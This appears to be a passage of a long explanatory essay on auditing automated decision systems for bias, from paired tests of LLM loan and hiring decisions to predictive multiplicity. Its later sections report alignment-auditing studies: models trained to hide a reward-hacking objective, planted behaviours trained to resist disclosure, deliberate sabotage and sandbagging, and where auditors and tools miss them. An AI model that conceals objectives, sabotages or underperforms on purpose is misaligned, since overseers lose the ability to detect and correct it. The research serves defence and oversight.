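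The paper gives the number of pairs as 2,500 but also marks the test as stopped early, so the real number was probably lower. Suppose it was 1,490, as it was for ethnicity in the same model. The reported effect and p-value would then imply that only the minority version succeeded in about 90 pairs and only the majority version in about 35:

(90 − 35) / 1,490 = 3.7%

(90 − 35)² / (90 + 35) = 24.2

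A McNemar statistic of 24.2 corresponds to a p-value of about one in a million, which easily passes the corrected threshold.

The reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, or about 15 of the 125. As in the hint experiments, some of the flips were probably random. But if random flips are equally common in both directions, religion must account for at least 55 of the 125. Even if all 15 or so citations were among those 55, the reasoning would have omitted religion in more than two thirds of them.

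### How large the effects are

About a third of the paper's 95% confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. Arcuschin and colleagues probably calculated the intervals with a method for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. For religion, they report an interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points, while the estimated counts above give about 2.2 to 5.2.

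Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because the corrections and filters remove borderline findings. This is a good reason to think the list of factors is incomplete, but it doesn't make the reported sizes too low. If anything, they may be too high, because keeping only the results that pass a strict threshold, and stopping as soon as they do, tends to select effects that chance has exaggerated.

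They also retested nine hiring factors on Gemma 3 12B, using all the résumés and three fresh sets of rewritten pairs. The four factors that earlier runs had flagged shifted acceptance by an average of 1.6 points, while the five that those runs had not flagged, such as willingness to relocate, shifted it by 2.0 points. The earlier runs covered several models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that unflagged factors may matter as much as flagged ones.

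### A check with planted biases

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the program could detect known biases by planting them in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 factors from the loan task, they instructed the model to approve every applicant on one side of the factor and reject every applicant on the other. They tested each factor in both directions, and each direction once with instructions to hide the bias and once with instructions to state it, for a total of 80 tests.

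The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and got the direction right every time. It correctly discarded all 40 stated biases, so it was right in 74 of 80 cases, or 92.5%. In all six failures, it detected the effect but wrongly concluded that the reasoning had cited the factor.

This check was easier than a real audit. The 20 factors came from the program's own proposals, so the check couldn't measure how often o3 fails to propose the right factor. A rule that always approves or always rejects is also much stronger than an effect of 3 points. Because every test had a planted bias, the check didn't measure how often the program flags a factor that has no effect. Benchmarks in which auditors don't know what to look for are a better test of those abilities.

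### What the search can miss

The program can find only factors that o3 proposes after reading 30 applications, and one run may miss effects that other runs find. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the program found an effect of sex every time, effects of fluent English and formal writing four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. It never found opposite effects for the same factor in different runs.

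The quality check also leaves many factors untested. It discarded 235 of 556 candidate factors (42%), including 65% of those for hiring. One of the discarded hiring factors was age. To make an applicant seem older, the rewriting model added jobs going back twenty years, which also gave the applicant more experience. The rating model accepted none of these pairs. Discarding them was right, but it does not show that the models ignore age. If the application includes a date of birth, an auditor could test age separately by changing only that date.

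The program counts a factor as cited even when a model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, sometimes described applicants' demographics as irrelevant to a loan. If a model often dismisses a factor but uses it anyway, its stated reasons are false, yet the program drops the factor. The program reported only three effects for Grok, partly because Grok mentions demographics so often. It mentioned one factor about race in 67.5% of ordinary responses to university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Auditors should therefore also examine the factors that the program dropped.

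A model's reasoning can also cite a proxy for the real factor. Suppose a loan applicant mentions volunteering at a mosque, and the model approves the loan, citing the applicant's "community involvement". That explanation looks innocent, but the model might not have given the same credit for volunteering at a sports club. The program doesn't recognise such substitutes, so it would probably report religion as unstated. The auditor would then have to compare the model's decisions when the application mentions a mosque and when it mentions a sports club, to find out whether religion or volunteering made the difference.

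Errors in recognising citations matter less than these problems. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and the model that checks for citations agreed with them on 84. It more often detected a citation that wasn't there than missed a real one, so it is more likely to overlook an unstated factor than to report one falsely.

An unstated factor may also be legitimate. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave others to judge whether it is improper. A lender might reasonably consider an applicant's debts even when the reasoning doesn't mention them, but would struggle to defend favoring applicants who write formally. Most factors that affect decisions appear in the reasoning. Of 99 factors that significantly shifted QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the program dropped 96 because the reasoning cited them.

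Whether a model mentions a factor can depend on the operator's instructions. In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Republican. The instruction raised its rate of agreement with the statements by 19 percentage points, and its reasoning mentioned the assigned identity in 18% of cases. When they also told it to conceal the identity, the shift was 23 points and the reasoning never mentioned the identity.

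### Other ways to find suspects

O3 proposes factors without seeing any decisions, so it can't use unusual decisions as clues. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a system's actual judgments instead. It examines reward models, which score the answers of other language models. For one reward model, it took 50 pairs of scored answers, generated possible explanations for the scores, and filtered out poor ones by testing them on altered answers. This left six suspected tendencies, including scoring prestigious-sounding language higher.

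*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) looks for words in a prompt that change the output. In one experiment, a model wrote stories from news headlines, and the method identified words associated with right-leaning stories. The model also wrote right-leaning stories more often from new headlines containing many of those words than from randomly chosen headlines. A pattern found by searching one set of outputs may be a coincidence, so an auditor needs to test it on new cases.

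Arcuschin and colleagues suggest having a program repeatedly refine the factors it proposes. It would need to look for evidence against its own ideas, which language models often fail to do. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fitted the rule. The models tended to propose sequences that would confirm their current guess. Instructions designed to counter this tendency raised their success rate from 42% to 56%.

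Auditors can't replace a paired test by asking the model what it would have decided without a particular fact. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that models answer this question poorly, and that telling them to ignore race or sex sometimes increased the bias. Decisions became fairer when a model could send the question to a copy of itself that hadn't seen the fact, which amounts to running the second half of a paired test.

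### Whether other audits agree

Other audits from 2026 tested the direction of these effects without the same program. The results of the résumé test by Gao and colleagues mostly match. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. An audit of hiring alone would have missed the pay disadvantage.

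The direction of bias varies between studies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore, which still contained clues to ethnicity in the languages listed and to sex in the hobbies. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and it increased them in some models.

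## What decisions alone cannot settle

An auditor who can't answer a question about a system may need more evidence of the same kind or a different kind of evidence. A fact about a system is identifiable if enough of the available kind of evidence could settle it. An approval gap between two groups is identifiable from decision records, because a larger sample gives a more exact figure. The invented lender's reason for listing certain postcodes is not identifiable from decision records. The lender may have listed them because of bad loans or because of who lives there, and either aim could have produced the same records, however many there are.

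### Inputs that move together

Suppose again that the lender's records contain only low earners in listed postcodes, all refused, and high earners elsewhere, all approved. At least four simple rules fit these records perfectly.

| Applicant | In the records? | Rule 1: refuse low earners | Rule 2: refuse listed postcodes | Rule 3: refuse only if both apply | Rule 4: refuse if either applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
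| Low income, listed postcode | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| High income, unlisted postcode | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High income, listed postcode | No | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Low income, unlisted postcode | No | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

With query access, the auditor can submit one application of each missing kind. Each of the four rules gives a different pair of answers, so two queries are enough to choose among them. One query is not enough, because if the lender approves the high earner in a listed postcode, rules 1 and 3 both remain possible.

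Inputs rarely move together this perfectly. But if only 20 of 10,000 applicants break the pattern, nearly all the evidence for separating the effect of income from that of postcode comes from those 20. A regression on all 10,000 records will then give very uncertain estimates of both effects.

Auditors cannot separate some inputs even with queries. If an online form calculates age from date of birth, nobody can submit a file in which the two disagree. The auditor can't find out which one the software uses, but the answer doesn't affect the decision any applicant receives.

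A learned system's training data may have been ambiguous in the same way. If past borrowers' incomes and postcodes were closely correlated, formulas using either would have predicted repayment about equally well. Details such as the parameters' starting values may have determined which formula training produced.

### Equally accurate rules

Learned rules can also be equally accurate and still disagree about people in the data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example with 100 people, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The outcome is positive when exactly one of the facts is true. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, and four linear classifiers tie for the highest accuracy.

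| First fact | Second fact | Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | − | − | − | − | + |
| No | Yes | + | + | + | − | + |
| Yes | No | + | + | − | + | + |
| Yes | Yes | − | + | − | − | − |

Each classifier is correct for 75 people, and any two of them disagree on 50. Every person's prediction depends on which classifier the developer happens to choose. Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity.

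To measure it, they start with the model in use, h₀, and count as competitors all models h of the same type for which

error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. More recent papers, such as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), call this group of models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share that would change under any single competitor. In the example, with ε at zero, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%.

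Accuracy limits how much competing models can disagree. On a yes-or-no outcome, two models disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share of people they classify differently is at most 2 × error(h₀) + ε, where h₀ is the original model and ε is the extra error allowed in a competitor. If the original model is wrong about 2% of people and ε is one percentage point, a competitor can change at most 5% of the predictions. Few systems that predict people's behaviour are that accurate, so the limit is usually higher.

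Marx and colleagues trained linear models on ProPublica's COMPAS records, and the best model was wrong about 33% of the people. Another model, with an error rate less than one percentage point higher, gave different predictions for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within a percentage point of the best gave a different prediction. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, this share ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent reoffending, it was 73% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants.

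Competing models are easy to overlook. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models by a standard method, changing only its settings, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports more encouraging results for quick checks. In its experiments, a fairly small set of models gave results close to those from about two million, provided the set reflected variation in the training data as well as in the models' parameters. The earlier check may have missed so much because it varied only the settings.

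An auditor can query the model in use to find out how it treats a particular application, but there may be no good reason why the applicant faced that model rather than another. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a person refused by one model may have grounds to question the decision's fairness if an equally accurate model would approve them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that variation in the training data or the learning procedure can also make predictions arbitrary. The refused woman's postcode may have made the difference under the lender's model, even though the lender's choice of that model was nearly arbitrary.

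The choice of model may matter less if a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions that tested this. The experimenters randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models, to measure how much the choice of model affected admissions.

Two models can make the same decisions using different rules. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two models with almost the same accuracy and identical yes-or-no predictions. For one person, the first estimates a 9.3% risk and the second a 40.0% risk. If a lender using one of these models refused everyone whose estimated risk was above 50%, an auditor who saw only the decisions could not tell which score this person had. If the lender lowered its cutoff to 30%, it would refuse this person under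 the second model but not the first.

### How much a finite set of queries covers

Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can recover a system's exact behaviour by submitting every possible input, if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. An auditor could just about do this for the invented lender. If its form accepts whole numbers for income in thousands (0 to 200), years at an address (0 to 50) and missed payments (0 to 10), plus a listed or unlisted postcode, there are 201 × 51 × 11 × 2 = 225,522 possible applications. A form with forty yes-or-no questions would allow about a trillion. An auditor could not try every possible input to a language model that reads letters.

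Auditors need assumptions to learn anything about inputs they haven't tried. If the rule is a weighted sum, for example, a few well-chosen queries reveal a lot about how it treats other inputs. According to Cen and Alur, the assumptions must be broad enough to include the real system but narrow enough to let the auditor draw a conclusion. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if any rule is possible, the auditor learns nothing from one query about the answer to any other.

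Random sampling supports a more modest claim, about how often something happens. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applications at random from those the lender normally receives, changes only the name on each, and finds that no decision changes. If the true rate of such changes were π, the probability of seeing none in n pairs would be (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with side effects in small medical trials, gives the formula:

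upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 pairs, this is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. The shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that observing no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment causes none. If the lender decides a million applications a year, a change of name could still alter 1,000 decisions at that rate.

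The limit applies only to the kind of application the auditor sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. An auditor's limits for subgroups can be much weaker than the overall limit.

| Kind of application | Pairs tested | Decisions changed | Upper limit for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
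| All | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| From self-employed people | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| From people who arrived in the country recently | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| With a letter in Spanish | 0 | – | None |

Random queries are also a poor way to find rare triggers. Suppose a lender treats applicants differently if they mention a certain charity, and one applicant in 100,000 does. A random sample of 3,000 applications has about a 3% chance of including even one that mentions it. An auditor who suspected the charity could write 60 applications that mention it and probably learn in an afternoon whether it affects the lender's decisions.

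### The aim behind a rule

An auditor who recovered the whole rule still could not tell from it alone what it was meant to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but an operator's choice of rule is also human behaviour.

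They split an explanation of behaviour into a goal R and a planner p, which turns the goal into action and includes the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An explanation fits the behaviour π if p(R) = π. To give the observer every advantage, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Even an observer who can predict what a person will do in every situation cannot rule out any goal. Every goal fits the behaviour, because the person's planner, the process that turns goals into actions, could ignore the goal and always produce that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the observer could already predict what they would do.

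Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour probably would not reveal their real goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and some absurd explanations contain hardly anything else, such as that the person has no goal and simply acts this way, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. An explanation that most people would find reasonable also has to describe the person's particular biases, so it is probably longer. They argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer, and all their results assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

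Their most striking example reverses the sign of the goal. Let −p be a planner that does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A lender that skilfully pursues profit would approve exactly the same people as one that wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. The two explanations are also about equally simple, since the second needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

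A sign can also flip in less absurd ways. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She would call in either case, even though the two goals are opposites.

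An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might settle the question by checking whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they understood what each part of the procedure stood for. In practice, people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that judging her this way already relies on assumptions about how people pursue goals.

Normative assumptions are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose what serves their goals and make only random mistakes. This rules out the possibility that a profitable lender is trying to lose money and always failing. But it can mislead an auditor when mistakes are systematic. If a lender bases decisions on a list of postcodes that has no connection with repayment, the auditor may infer a hidden aim, although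 the lender may sincerely believe a bad theory about postcodes. The outcome test has the same weakness, because when approved borrowers from one group repay more often, the lender may be hostile to that group or may honestly underestimate how likely its members are to repay.

The absurd explanations are a minor problem for an auditor because nobody would believe them. It is harder when two plausible aims would lead to the same rule, as with the two possible reasons for the lender's postcode list. Assuming that the lender is rational does not show which aim it had. The auditor needs a case where the two aims would lead to different decisions, such as a postcode with many minority residents and a good repayment record. If the lender listed several such postcodes and left out white areas with worse records, concern about repayment becomes a poor explanation.

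This works the same way as separating income from postcode, but it requires a short list of possible aims. An auditor usually gets that list from outside the decisions, such as from the law, the operator's documents or knowledge of the business. For example, once the possible aims of a hospital's risk score were narrowed to predicting medical costs or illness, auditors could use patients' later results to tell which of the two the score tracked.

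### Settling a single question

None of this is fatal to auditing, because an auditor often needs only a yes or no about one kind of dependence. Cen and Alur put such questions in a standard form. A system f complies with a requirement if g(f) ≤ 0, where g is a number that the auditor can estimate from queries. If a regulator allows approval rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points,

g(f) = |approval rate of group A − approval rate of group B| − 0.05

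Two rules could differ for thousands of applicants and give the same value of g, and the auditor wouldn't need to tell them apart.

The number of queries an auditor needs depends on the question. Two applications that differ only in postcode but receive different decisions can prove that postcode matters. Proving that it never matters requires testing every possible application, unless the auditor can make assumptions about the rule. Estimating the average gap in approval rates between two groups takes a number of queries between these extremes. If approval rates are near 50%, estimating the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 770 random applications from each group. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 19,200, because five times the precision requires 25 times the queries. These numbers are the same for a points rule with four weights and a neural network with a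 billion parameters.

The estimate may still not show whether the system complies. With 770 applications per group and an observed gap of 3 points, the confidence interval runs from a 2-point gap in one direction to an 8-point gap in the other, so the true gap could be above or below the limit. The system then passes if the auditor has to presume compliance and fails if the auditor has to presume non-compliance. Cen and Alur note that presuming non-compliance gives the operator a reason to supply more evidence.

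Queries can answer many questions, such as how well a system works for an unusual group or whether its decisions burden one race more than others. They can't show what the developers intended or, Cen and Alur add, whether the developers followed good practice.

A stronger guarantee costs more. Godinot and colleagues cite a result by Yan and Zhang for an auditor who wants the estimate to hold even if the operator later switches to another model that gives the same answers to the audited queries. With random sampling, the number of queries grows in proportion to

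(1/ε²) × log(number of candidate models)

where ε is the error the auditor will accept. The logarithm grows slowly, so going from a million candidates to a billion raises the requirement by only half. But if the model could be any rule at all, the number of candidates is 2 multiplied by itself once for every possible input, and the logarithm is proportional to the number of inputs. The formula then asks for more queries than there are inputs to try. Godinot and colleagues prove that in this situation no cleverer choice of queries can beat random sampling, and they point out that many modern models come close to it.

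### Findings with a date

Operators also replace models for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the market. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) note that a thorough audit can take several months, so the system may have changed before the auditor reports. They propose that the auditor look for replacement models with the same gap between groups as the current one. To do this, the auditor needs a sample of the current system's decisions and a description of the models the operator might switch to.

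This requires less information than learning how the system decides every case. With two men and one woman, for example, there are eight possible combinations of approval and refusal, but the difference between the men's and the woman's approval rates can take only five values. However, Ajarra and Basu find that the number of samples needed is about the same as for learning the model, apart from constant factors. They also prove that the task is impossible if the replacement can be a model of unlimited complexity. An auditor can still estimate the gap in the system now in use.

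In a test with 1,000 decisions sampled from the COMPAS records, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points. A replacement model with the right gap may also treat individuals quite differently. Marx and colleagues trained models on similar records and found that switching from one model to another that was almost as accurate could change one in six predictions.

Ajarra and Basu cite evidence that frequent updates to language models can change how the models treat different groups. An operator that rents a model from another company may not know when it has changed. According to Cen and Alur, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a new assessment after major changes, while New York's hiring law requires an audit before first use and then every year. If a vendor updates its hiring software monthly, an annual audit covers only one of the year's twelve versions.

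An auditor who tests every version has to correct for false alarms, as when testing many factors at once. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data in several audits undermines the usual statistical guarantees.

To detect changes to a system, auditors can keep a fixed set of applications and resubmit it regularly. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same file, a changed decision shows that the operator has altered something. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen applications gets a new answer after an update, then by the rule of three the update probably affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 applications of the kind sampled. An update that affects only letters in Spanish would go unnoticed if the set contained none.

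## Audits of systems whose real basis is known

An auditor who reports that a lender's model penalises certain postcodes seldom finds out whether the report was right. The lender may deny the finding, settle the case or replace the model without revealing the rule. Researchers have studied COMPAS for years, yet no outsider has established how much the questionnaire answers affect its scores. A finding of no bias is even harder to check, because an auditor who missed a bias would report the same thing.

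Researchers can check auditors' findings against the truth by deliberately building a behaviour or bias, called a planted behaviour, into a test system. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their search program on biases they had planted in a loan model, but the program itself had proposed those biases. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a stricter test called the auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour and the auditors have to find it without knowing what it is.

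When researchers know a system's real basis, they can measure how often an audit method detects a real bias and how often it reports one that isn't there. Suppose a method flags 58% of biased lenders and 20% of fair ones. If 100 of 1,000 lenders are biased, the method flags 58 of them and 180 of the 900 fair ones, so only about 24% of the lenders it flags are biased.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the training process assigns it. Three of the four teams detected it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

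This result is encouraging because an objective is the kind of "basis" that is hardest to infer from decisions alone. But it comes from only one model and four teams. A team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to run the game often enough for good statistics.

Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, a language model that plans its own investigation and uses tools. The agent could question the model under audit, search that model's training data and examine its internal calculations. In one run, the agent found signs in the internal calculations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it.

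A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the improvement may come more from repetition than from better investigation. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

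### Fifty-six models to investigate

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on more than one model. They chose 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using either sample conversations that showed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. Each version then went through one of two kinds of further training that made it less likely to admit the behaviour. Covering every combination produced 56 models.

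The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always converse with the audited model, and in most tests it also had one additional tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess described it. Each tool was tested in 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 runs.

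Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. One makes the model begin its reply with chosen words, another has it write the user's next message instead of its own, and the third has it continue a piece of text outside any conversation. In the "varied prompts" versions of these tools, a second language model writes many different prompts and returns all the results together.

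| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three text tools, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering internal calculations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

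The last row shows one of five tools that need access to the model's internals. None of the five did as well overall as the three varied-prompt tools, which don't need that access. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest class of models to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models given the more effective of the two kinds of training against disclosure.

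Success rates differed greatly between the two ways of planting a behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two classes of model that had learned from documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% for the models that had learned from conversations, since the four classes are equal in size. The tool asks a model to continue a document, so it suits models that learned from documents. It may be much less useful for a natural bias that no document in the training data describes.

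The average success rate was 22.2% in the hardest class, where models had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against disclosure. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

The number of runs also makes the results look more precise than they are. Sixteen attempts on the same model show how reliably the investigator finds that model's behaviour, but not how well it would find a behaviour outside the fourteen tested. The comparison between tools is more reliable than the success rates, because every tool was tested on the same models.

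### Evidence that investigators fail to use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several causes.

The investigator never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs in which it was available. With the plain version of the tool, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the varied-prompt version reliably brought out in document-trained models. Both versions draw on the same information, but the plain one requires the investigator to think of good prompts.

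A tool can also distract investigators. Petri holds conversations with a model in many prepared scenarios, a large share of which concern high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They did better on some behaviours, identifying models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries. They did worse on others, identifying models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. With the tool for encouraging honesty, models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

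Auditors can find relevant evidence and still explain it wrongly. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Similarly, an auditor of the invented lender might notice that refusals cluster in certain streets and wrongly conclude that the lender penalises old houses.

Auditors can also lose evidence when they summarize it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work but not to hide what they did. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations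 almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the sabotage was lost in averages over thousands of conversations. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An average gap in approval rates can similarly hide a rare but blatant refusal, so auditors should read the most extreme cases as well as calculate averages.

### Models with nothing to find

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and an investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark therefore measures how often a tool helps investigators find a behaviour, but not how often it leads them to make a false accusation. False accusations matter to a regulator, who could hardly bring ten alternative charges against a lender and claim success if one of them was true.

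*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners set up with five models. Two of the models deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that didn't affect their scores. At first, the auditors could examine the models' internal calculations but couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three of the others. When they could also train the models, they identified the underperforming model they had missed, but they still misclassified three of the five.

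Blind guessing would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't prove that the auditors were worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from so few models and a single team of auditors. But the game shows how easily auditors can mistake unusual behaviour for evidence of a hidden fault. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor flagged neither of the two models in that game that had no hidden fault, although both behaved badly enough to raise some suspicion.

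### From naming a behaviour to predicting decisions

An investigator can correctly guess that a model favours Russia without knowing how often it does so or what triggers it. Similarly, an auditor of the invented lender might guess that its decisions have "something to do with postcodes", but would still have to find out which postcodes matter, how much they matter and whether income can offset them.

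In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten stated facts. Each model had its own rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models also learned to give true explanations, a third learned to give false ones that cited only irrelevant facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

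The auditor, again a language model, saw ten random cases with the model's decisions. It wrote a rule, and a second language model used that rule to predict the decisions in 90 more cases. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, depending on what else the auditor saw.

| Extra information | Model not trained to explain | Model gives true explanations | Model gives false explanations |
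|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Labelled internal features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| (Tree-fitting program, ten cases only) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

True explanations were more useful than any tool for examining the model's internals. When explanations were missing or false, the most useful information came from gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients. A gradient is like a very small paired test calculated from inside the model. It measures how much the model's leaning towards yes or no would change if part of the input changed very slightly. Most other internal tools hardly helped. Zhong and colleagues found that the output of these tools depended mainly on which fact was being examined, such as the car's colour, and very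 little on whether that fact affected the decision.

The last row shows a conventional program, not a language model, that searches for small decision trees consistent with the ten cases. It had no access to the model's internals, yet it came within about three points of the best internal tool in every column and almost matched it when explanations were false. It had one big advantage, because it searched only for small trees and the rule was a small tree. An auditor who knows what kind of rule to expect may therefore gain about as much from that knowledge as from access to the model's internals.

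Auditors did much better when the rule was simple. In models not trained to explain themselves, auditors using relevance patching correctly predicted 96.6% of decisions for rules that used one fact and 60.8% for rules that used four. Always guessing the more common decision would be right up to 60% of the time. Relevance patching helped auditors name the relevant facts more than it helped them predict decisions, since prediction also requires knowing the exact thresholds. In the same models, it raised their score for naming facts by 16.8 points and their share of correct predictions by 4.7 points.

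These auditors had to use the ten cases they were given, as if they had only a short set of decision records. The advantage of relevance patching over no extra information grew to about ten points when auditors had three cases and shrank when they had more. A real auditor with query access could also choose the cases, changing one fact at a time. The experiment therefore applies mainly to audits with few queries, and it probably understates what an outsider can learn with many.

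### Are planted behaviours realistic?

These results all come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and a bias that arose naturally could be easier or harder to find. Narrow training on one behaviour can leave clear traces in a model's internal calculations, which would make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually from millions of ordinary examples. But the AuditBench models were also trained not to disclose their behaviour, whereas a lender's model would normally have no such training, so the right question might reveal a bias.

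The way researchers plant a behaviour can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) The quality of the models' ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Some could no longer explain their decisions at all, because their training had rewarded only the word "yes" or "no".

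Wang and colleagues trained new models with the same rules by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more useful the logit lens became. This tool translates a model's unfinished calculations into the words they currently point towards. It was one of the tools that hardly helped in the original experiment, perhaps partly because the original training had damaged the models. Across 19 models from another collection, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The models differed in other ways too, so these correlations don't establish the cause, but they are a good reason not to dismiss a tool because it failed on one set of test models.

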